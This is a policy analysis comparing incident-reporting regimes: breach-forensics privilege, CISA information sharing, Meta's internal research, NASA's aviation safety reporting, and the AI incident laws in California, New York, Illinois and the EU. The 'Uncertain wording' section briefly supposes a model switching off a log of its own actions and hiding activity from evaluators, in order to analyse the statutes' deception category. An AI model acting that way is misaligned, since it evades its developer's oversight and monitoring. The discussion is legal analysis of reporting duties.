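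Many lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. If a forensic firm recommends nine improvements and the company makes only three, the victims of a later breach can use the other six as evidence of negligence. Some lawyers instead passed on the advice orally or wrote their own summaries. Investigators said details got lost or garbled, and one pointed out that nobody can read a client a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Without a document, a company's technical staff also found it harder to persuade managers to pay for better security.

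Lawyers were more willing to ask for a written report on a breach if the company's security had been good, and less willing if it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. The written record therefore leaves out many of the failures that other companies could learn the most from. Anyone who studied only these reports would probably conclude that breached companies had better security than they did.

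Lawyers' efforts to secure privilege also affected the investigations. Some lawyers replaced the forensic firm that already knew the client's network, because a court might regard that firm's work as ordinary business. The new firm then had to learn the network while the intruder might still be inside it, although it had no earlier mistakes of its own to hide. Lawyers also limited who could join important calls, so the employees who knew the systems best sometimes had to leave after answering a question. One investigator said that evidence could disappear while requests passed through the lawyers.

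### What outsiders lose

Insurers could use forensic reports to learn which defences work and charge safer companies less, but they almost never receive written findings. An insurance broker described lawyers who showed slides but would not let insurers copy or photograph them. Lawyers said that sharing a report might waive privilege. Many thought a court would probably allow such sharing, but they didn't want their client to be the test case. Apart from privilege, some feared that the insurer would use the report to refuse a claim or raise the price of cover. Insurers mostly put up with not getting the reports, since they would have to pay if a customer sued the breached company and won.

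*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports on AI incidents before settling major claims. Several of its authors work for insurers, which would benefit from the data. The recommendation could work only if insurers followed it together, because some cyber insurers already fear losing customers to less demanding rivals.

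Regulators got more information when they had more power over companies. One lawyer always cooperated with the Securities and Exchange Commission because clients had to keep dealing with it. Many lawyers saw less reason to cooperate with the Federal Trade Commission, which they thought would either do nothing or punish the company harshly regardless. A state insurance regulator could usually get information by threatening to revoke a company's licence. Another regulator rarely received full reports but often didn't need them to decide whether a company had broken the law. The lack of full reports may therefore harm enforcement less than it harms learning, which depends on details that regulators don't need to enforce the law.

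### Was the caution worth it?

Suppose a written report is worth $40,000 to a company because it makes another breach less likely, but would add $1 million to a settlement if plaintiffs obtained it. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the report's expected cost is $100,000, and a lawyer who advises against writing it serves the client well. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected cost is $10,000, and the same advice leaves the client $30,000 worse off.

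Most breaches seem closer to the second case. Few lead to a lawsuit, and courts dismiss many of the suits before discovery. A bank that has lost 100 million customers' data has good reason to expect discovery, but a small firm with locked files usually doesn't. Yet the law firms most determined to avoid written reports were those that handled many small incidents for insurers. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that these firms may emphasize privilege partly to protect their business, since privilege is the main reason to put a lawyer in charge of a technical job. Lawyers could also avoid reports without any cynicism, because a client may blame them for a report that plaintiffs quote in court but is unlikely to trace a later breach to the lack of one.

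Fear of liability had much less effect on security testing before a breach. Courts rarely protect these tests from disclosure, so a company that runs one may be creating evidence against itself, as in Arlen's argument about companies that monitor their employees. Lawyers did soften some test results, and one told a forensic firm to leave an alarming report as a draft. But most interviewees thought companies kept testing because preventing a breach was worth far more to them than the added legal risk.

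Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege covering a company's whole response to a data breach. It would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved, and would survive if the company shared its findings with an insurer or regulator. Because the privilege alone would help negligent companies hide their failures, they would also require companies to disclose standard facts about serious breaches and perhaps to preserve logs and other technical evidence for plaintiffs. Companies could then write frankly about their mistakes, but would not control all the evidence of them.

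### A law that protected sharing

Congress had already tried to reduce the legal risk of sharing some security information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as technical signs of an attack, and "defensive measures" against attacks, when they follow its rules. To be protected when sharing with the federal government, a company must generally use a process run by the Department of Homeland Security. Sharing this way also doesn't waive privilege. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

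In 2016 the department set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free, voluntary service that lets participants exchange this information by computer in real time. The department's inspector general gives the figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
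| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators is a poor measure of how many companies were willing to share. It fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. The agency running the service partly blamed the loss of one federal contributor, which had supplied about 9 million items, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from one security company that joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants.

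The number of participants is more informative, and it fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The Act's protections were in force throughout, so a loss of protection can't explain the fall. Federal agencies left at almost exactly the same rate as everyone else, although they had much less reason than companies to worry about private lawsuits. The inspector general blamed poor outreach by the agency. Of the 135 participants the inspector general approached, ten answered, all of them private, and they found the service useful.

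The Act also protects companies that share indicators with one another, and the table doesn't count those exchanges, so low use of the service doesn't show that the Act failed. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, concluded that the Act had improved sharing between the government and others, who previously had no convenient way to exchange such data. The new tools may have contributed as much to that improvement as the legal protection did.

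The figures do show that removing a legal risk isn't enough to make companies share. The earlier inequality for voluntary sharing left out the cost of sharing. A company has to connect its systems, remove personal data and check what it sends, while most of the benefit goes to others. If that work costs more than the company gains, it won't take part even if it faces no legal risk.

The Act also did little to address the main fear of breached companies, which is being sued over the weak security that let the intruder in. It protects a company from lawsuits over its decision to share an indicator, but customers can still sue over the weak security and use discovery to look for evidence of it. Because the Act protects sharing information but not writing it down, it gives lawyers no new reason to allow a full account of what went wrong.

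Even this limited protection is uncertain. Congress first set the Act to expire in September 2025 and has since let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A temporary funding measure extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a push for a ten-year renewal through the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wouldn't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Measuring whether companies shared less with one another during the lapses could test the Act better than the table does.

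### Meta's research before and after the leak

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, had copied before leaving. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta the following month, had studied how Instagram affected teenagers. According to one internal slide, 32 per cent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that some of the research involved only 40 teenagers. It also said that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, girls who struggled were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it did harm.

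Four years later, *The Washington Post* reported on documents that current and former employees had given to Congress. The employees alleged that after the leak, Meta's lawyers began screening, editing and sometimes blocking research on sensitive subjects, including children. Researchers were allegedly advised to involve lawyers so that privilege would cover their work, and to avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings. This advice closely resembles what breach lawyers told forensic firms. Jason Sattizahn, who had studied Meta's virtual reality products, also said a manager had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a teenager described sexual approaches to a younger brother.

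Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from selected examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to virtual reality since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of studies shows that research continued, but we can't tell from it what the lawyers removed. Privacy law might explain why Meta deleted some recordings, but it doesn't explain why Meta would advise researchers to choose vaguer words.

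A court in Washington saw some of the lawyers' advice in the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to young users. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold certain communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings about teenagers. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which denies privilege to advice that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. A judge can apply it without finding that the client committed fraud, so the ruling didn't decide the District's case. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

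### The 2026 trials

Internal research became evidence in two trials that ended in March 2026. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their products as a child. It awarded $6 million in total and assigned Meta 70 per cent of the responsibility. Meta disputed both verdicts.

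The research was only part of the evidence. New Mexico's investigators had also set up accounts posing as children, and the Los Angeles jury heard about the woman's life and the design of the products. The verdicts therefore can't show how much the research hurt Meta. But a lawyer at another technology company could reasonably conclude that a study of harm to children may one day be shown to a jury.

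### Deterrence or exposure?

The alleged changes after 2021 are consistent with liability deterring research. A study of harm to teenagers may help parents and regulators much more than it helps the company, whereas a security test protects the company from losses. Meta therefore had less reason than a breached company to accept the legal risk. The leak had also shown that frank internal writing could become public. But bad publicity and lost users would have given Meta a reason to restrict research even if nobody could sue.

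Meta's conduct before the leak supports the other reading, that lawsuits exposed existing concealment. Its researchers wrote candidly about Instagram in 2019 and 2020, but the company kept their findings internal. In another study from that period, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the result, according to a court filing by school districts suing the company. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The public learned of the study through the lawsuit in November 2025.

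Both readings are probably right about different decisions. Meta was already keeping unwelcome findings private before the large wave of lawsuits over children's safety, so fear of those lawsuits doesn't explain that choice well. It better explains the later advice about privilege and wording, which would mainly help a company defend itself in court. Protecting research from lawsuits might therefore lead a company like Meta to study more and write more frankly, but would give it little reason to publish what it found. Without discovery, the public would have had to rely on another employee willing to copy the documents.

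## Aviation: reports protected from punishment

A pilot who descends too early and notices in time could help others by giving an honest account of the mistake, but someone might use that account against the pilot. A forensic investigator faces much the same problem after a data breach. Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has reduced this risk in American aviation by letting pilots, mechanics and other aviation workers describe their own mistakes in confidence.

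### Why NASA receives the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) reports that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

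The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, except in serious cases such as crimes, accidents and recklessness. Most aviation organizations still opposed the programme. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their distrust to their belief that the FAA had manipulated or left out data in its earlier work on near misses between aircraft. The FAA had also run a system for reporting near misses from 1968 to 1971, which initially promised immunity. It revoked that promise after about a year, and so few reports then came in that it abandoned the system.

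The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but can't punish pilots, to take over. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to testimony to Congress that Eisenbraun cites. The FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase. NASA's role probably mattered a lot, though the FAA had also persuaded pilots' and controllers' organizations to recommend the new system to their members. The earlier collapse suggests that immunity mattered too, because the FAA ran that system throughout and withdrew only the protection.

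### How a report loses its author's name

The reporter fills in a paper or online form, which has a separate strip for a name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name still attached. NASA also leaves the name on reports of accidents, which it sends to the FAA and the accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board.

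For any other report, an analyst may phone the author for more detail. NASA then removes the strip, date-stamps it and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also deletes the names of other people and companies, and eventually destroys the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

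The analysts don't check a report's claims with anyone else. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the system's rules forbid it and that there is no money for investigations. The database therefore records what reporters believed happened.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

Reynard, who directed ASRS, distinguished two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" stops the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. "Transactional immunity" protects the person who reported even if the FAA learns of the violation another way, for example from a controller. Reynard thought a reporting system might work without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

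The FAA's current policy grants transactional immunity only under certain conditions. The agency may still find that a violation took place, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years; and
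- the person proves that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The waiver covers only the person named on the report's identification strip. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) describes captains who wrote that they were also reporting for their first officers, but this did not protect the first officers. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

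Suppose a pilot has flown at the wrong altitude, sees a 5 per cent chance that someone else will tell the FAA, and would lose $20,000 in pay from a suspension. Filing a report is worth $1,000 to that pilot. If nobody else could have noticed the mistake, the waiver is worth nothing, though use immunity still makes reporting fairly safe. The waiver should therefore mainly attract reports of mistakes that others might have seen. For reports of other mistakes, NASA depends on people wanting to prevent accidents and trusting its promise of confidentiality.

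### The dispute over deterrence

The original waiver was broader. One person's report protected everyone involved in the incident, and the FAA dropped its investigation when it learned that someone had filed. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending the waiver but keeping the reports confidential. He said that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116 because of the waiver. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

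Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, thought the agency was exaggerating the damage. About 28 per cent of the halted cases had failed because the FAA didn't ask NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. Burton found problems with the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 per cent. That leaves about a third of the cases, so Bond was partly right. But neither side showed whether pilots broke more rules because they expected a waiver, so the effect on deterrence remained unclear.

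Under a compromise that took effect in July 1979, each person had to file separately, and the FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. Anyone with an earlier violation on record was ineligible for the waiver of penalties, though the FAA later counted only violations from the previous five years. A careless pilot can therefore escape a penalty once but not repeatedly. Reynard thought the earlier, broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme.

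### What the reports changed

Some reports led to specific fixes. On a dark night in the late 1970s, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The report of this incident was the second of its kind that NASA had received. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. In 2023, after a warning about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

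NASA also credits the reports with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical parts of a flight. The reports' influence on a general rule like this one is harder to judge, because regulators would also have had evidence from accidents.

By April 2026 ASRS had issued more than 8,150 alerts, but it can't order anyone to act on them. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of the first three months, says the FAA and others replied to 108 of the first 130. A reply doesn't always mean the alert was news to the recipient. Bond argued in 1979 that the FAA already knew about most of the problems, and in 2023 the FAA answered one alert about Charlotte by saying that the airport was aware of it. Reynard acknowledged that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

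### What the number of reports can't tell us

The table combines Eisenbraun's figure for the early years with those from an older NASA briefing and the *ASRS Program Briefing*.

| Period | Reports received |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | More than 5,000 a year |
| 1993 | 30,303 |
| 2009 | 48,986 |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. Walsh reports in *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* that NASA regards the record numbers as a sign of a healthy safety culture. That may be right, but online forms have also made reporting easier, and some airlines forward copies of reports from their own programmes. The 1979 compromise also gave every crew member a reason to file separately about the same event. The 39 per cent fall in reports in 2020 surely reflects the collapse in air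 travel during the pandemic more than any loss of trust.

Controllers sent 44.5 per cent of the early reports but only 3 per cent of those in February 2026. They now have their own programme, so the drop does not mean that they have become afraid to report.

NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air. They can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is. As with data breaches, working out what share of incidents people report requires a separate estimate of the total. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. The share is probably lower for pilots' own errors, because pilots are rarely to blame for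 hitting a bird.

Over-reporting is less of a risk for ASRS than it was for the British data regulator. ASRS even tells readers of its newsletter, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" Its analysts select only some reports for full analysis. Reynard said the staff could not define a trivial report, because one that looks unimportant may point to a real problem when they read it alongside others.

### Compulsory reporting and just culture in Europe

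Since November 2015, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and some other staff to report listed types of event that may pose a significant risk to safety. They normally report to their employer within 72 hours of learning of the event, and the employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. Employers and governments must also run voluntary reporting systems for other hazards. In 2026 the Commission extended the compulsory list to drones and information security, according to cyviation's *EU extends mandatory incident reporting*.

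Because the law can require people to report their own mistakes, it also has to protect them. Under "just culture", front-line staff are not punished for decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". The protection doesn't cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. For example, a controller should be safe from punishment for misjudging a gap in heavy traffic, but probably not for knowingly ignoring a collision alarm.

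An employer may not penalize staff on the basis of a report. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use its contents against the reporter or anyone it mentions. Governments may not bring proceedings over an accidental violation that they learned of only from the report. The American waiver is stronger in that it can apply even when the FAA also learned of the violation from another source, but weaker in that it doesn't cover colleagues mentioned in the report.

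National criminal law takes priority over the ban on proceedings, however, and victims can still sue. The fear of prosecution has some basis. After a fatal Ansett New Zealand crash in 1995, police obtained the cockpit voice recording, which investigators use to find out what went wrong, and prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter. A jury acquitted him in 2001. The case involved an accident outside Europe and a compulsory recording, so it's only indirect evidence about voluntary reports, though pilots deciding whether to report a mistake may overlook those differences.

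The European Commission (2021) found that the regulation had increased the number of reports and improved their quality, but that most member states still needed to set up the required arrangements between aviation authorities and the courts or prosecutors. Some had not named a body to protect reporters. A 2026 paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reports a steady 32 to 35 reports per 1,000 airport movements over the previous four years. Unlike a raw count, this rate accounts for changes in traffic, but it doesn't distinguish a greater willingness to report from more hazards.

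### How far the comparison with AI goes

Wei and Heim looked for lessons for AI in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The conference version, Wei and Heim (2026), calls the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by an agency that doesn't regulate the industry. Few of the systems tried both to learn from incidents and to hold someone accountable, because the threat of a fine discourages reports that others could learn from. Regulators usually handled mandatory reports, while other agencies ran the systems that did not punish reporters.

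Wei and Heim conclude that AI may need several reporting systems with different aims. This seems sensible, but they deliberately chose industries where reporting was already well established, so their comparison can show which designs are common there but not which features made people report.

The biggest difference is that ASRS protects individuals, while the new AI laws require companies to report. The FAA can relieve a pilot's main worry by waiving its own penalty. An AI company may worry more about lawsuits from customers and shareholders, which a regulator's waiver doesn't prevent. The FAA's conditions would also be harder for a large company to meet, since it has far more chances than a single pilot to commit a violation within five years.

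An AI developer is more like an airline with its own internal reporting programme. According to NASA's paper, fear of liability can distort a company's investigations, and the company may suppress findings that make it look bad. Even if a company is honest internally, its warnings may stay inside the company, as United's did in 1974.

ASRS is a better model for reports by a developer's employees. An engineer who had accidentally given an AI system too much access to a network could report the mistake confidentially to an agency that doesn't enforce the law. But an airline pilot is hard to identify among thousands once NASA removes the names from a report. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an employer might still recognize an incident, and perhaps the engineer. The engineer also has less personal stake in reporting than a pilot, who would probably die in the crash that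 a report might prevent.

Aircraft incidents are more alike, too. Many pilots fly the same approach to the same runway, so NASA could recognize the second Las Vegas report as the same hazard. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when someone attacks an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. The agent may combine tools and data in a way that never arose in testing, so investigators might need its memory, permissions and logs. Removing everything that identifies the company could make such a report useless. Different incidents may still share a cause, such as a weakness in one widely used model, but researchers don't yet know how to tell when they do.

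Finally, ASRS relies on a strong regulator. The FAA licenses pilots and can suspend them, and ASRS doesn't replace the reports that other rules require. No American agency licenses AI developers in this way. In the earlier example, the report was worth $1,000 to the pilot because the FAA had a 5 per cent chance of hearing about the mistake anyway. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, the report would be worth only $20. An AI regulator that rarely discovers incidents by itself would have little to offer in return for a report.

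## AI incident-reporting laws in the United States and the European Union

The AI incident-reporting laws of 2025 and 2026 rely mainly on fines for failing to report, because AI regulators have nothing like the FAA's power to waive a pilot's penalty in return for a report. California's reporting requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. The European Union has required developers of the largest models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and has been able to fine them since August 2026.

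### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

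Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
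- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault,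 extortion or theft if a human did it.

The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

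Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. Incident reports and these summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES and the state attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

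SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow the safety framework they must publish under the Act. Neither ban covers a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, but an honest statement can still break the law if it was unreasonable.

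Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. The penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for breaking it.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's four categories almost word for word but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Route Fifty's *Hochul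 signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's rule as covering only incidents that have definitely taken place, but SB 53 uses the word "discovering", which is less clear than that interpretation suggests.

Under the RAISE Act, New York developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office may write rules requiring further information after an incident, without a new statute. The penalty for a repeated violation can be up to $3 million. Unlike SB 53, the act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

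Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same categories and maximum penalties as New York's law, and also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have a reasonable belief that it occurred. But developers must send each report to both the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Only the attorney general can sue them for a penalty.

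From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the law's sections on safety frameworks and public statements, but doesn't directly check whether the developer reported its incidents. The developer may bar the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. Lawyers handling data breaches similarly let insurers see slides but not photograph them.

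The start date for incident reporting in Illinois is unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists reporting after the words "beginning January 1, 2028", but in the Act that date applies only to the framework and the audit. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due in January 2029, a year after New York's, which suggests that legislators expected the first reports in 2028.

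### The European duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes two incident-reporting duties. The first covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run a power grid. The second covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Both duties depend on the same definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

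Providers of high-risk systems must report an incident to the national authority where it happened. They normally have up to 15 days after becoming aware of it, but only 10 if someone died and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most providers are therefore unlikely to have to report incidents under these rules before December 2027.

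Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". For models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach includes the theft of a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to meet the Act's vaguer standard in some other way.

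The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of many duties for high-risk systems, but the Act's list of those duties omits the article on incident reports, so the fine for failing to file a report seems to depend on national law. Officials who receive reports must keep trade secrets and other confidential information private.

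| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines it happened, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Has facts supporting a reasonable belief | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
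| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027 or 2028 | Duty August 2025, fines August 2026 |

### Uncertain wording

The American laws are vaguest about the fourth category, deception, which is the only one that requires no injury or damage. For example, a developer's model doing ordinary programming work inside the company might switch off a log that would have recorded its actions. The company would have to decide whether this was deceptive or just a clumsy way to finish the task, and whether it demonstrated a "materially increased" risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. None of the three statutes specifies the level of risk against which to measure the increase, and two honest safety teams could easily disagree.

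The exclusion for evaluations is also narrow. It probably doesn't apply if a model hides its activity from the people monitoring a test of its hacking ability, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. A developer could still argue that it applies.

The second category has a different problem, which is that it's unclear when a catastrophic risk "materializes." A model running without supervision might attack a hospital's network and do $40 million of damage without hurting anyone. The developer would have to report the attack if a risk materializes whenever an event of the feared kind causes some harm, but not if it materializes only when losses pass $1 billion. The narrower reading fits the definition better, because the definition makes the numerical thresholds part of the risk.

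In the EU, the word "indirectly" is hard to apply. If a person dies by suicide after confiding in a chatbot for months, nobody may be able to tell whether the chatbot contributed. Under the Code, a developer that suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved must report within ten days. For a widely used model, this could lead to the over-reporting seen in data protection. The American laws are less likely to have this effect, because only a few companies train frontier models and the threshold is so high.

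### Which mistake costs more

All four laws penalize failing to report a reportable incident, and none penalizes an unnecessary report. But a report can still lead to a lawsuit. In the earlier example of a $1 million fine, which is also California's maximum, the company saved money by breaking the law, because not reporting cost it $100,000 on average and reporting cost it $170,000.

The result changes if New York's reporting duty also applies. The possible fines double to $2 million, and the expected cost of not reporting rises to $200,000. A second report might add $20,000 of staff time, so reporting becomes slightly cheaper at $190,000. If Illinois's duty applies as well, not reporting costs $300,000 and reporting costs $210,000. The three laws together therefore encourage reporting more than any one of them does, provided that each additional report doesn't make a lawsuit over the incident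 more likely. The example also assumes the maximum fines, and courts may well impose less.

The chance of discovery matters more than the number of states. An incident that injures people will probably become public anyway, so the developer gains little by hiding it. But when a model deceives its developer, the only evidence may be in the developer's own logs. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent instead of the example's 10, the expected cost of silence across the three states is $30,000, compared with $210,000 for reporting. Reports of deception are also the most likely to give regulators warning before anyone gets hurt.

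The EU's fines are large enough to matter even if the chance of paying one is small. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a 1 per cent chance of paying it has an expected cost of €3 million. But deception that harms nobody isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, so the developer doesn't have to report it. The American states do require a report, but their fines are small.

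Whistleblowers make violations more likely to be discovered. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Illinois has similar protections, but its public-records exemption refers to employee reports under Section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. This is presumably a drafting error, but it could make employees doubt that their reports are exempt from disclosure.

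### Can someone else use the report?

None of these laws protects incident reports the way ASRS protects pilots' reports. The exemption from public-records requests stops a journalist from obtaining California's copy of a report, but it does not stop the attorney general from using the report in a case under another law, and it does not mention the copy the developer keeps. SB 53 also says it does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", and the New York and Illinois laws have similar wording.

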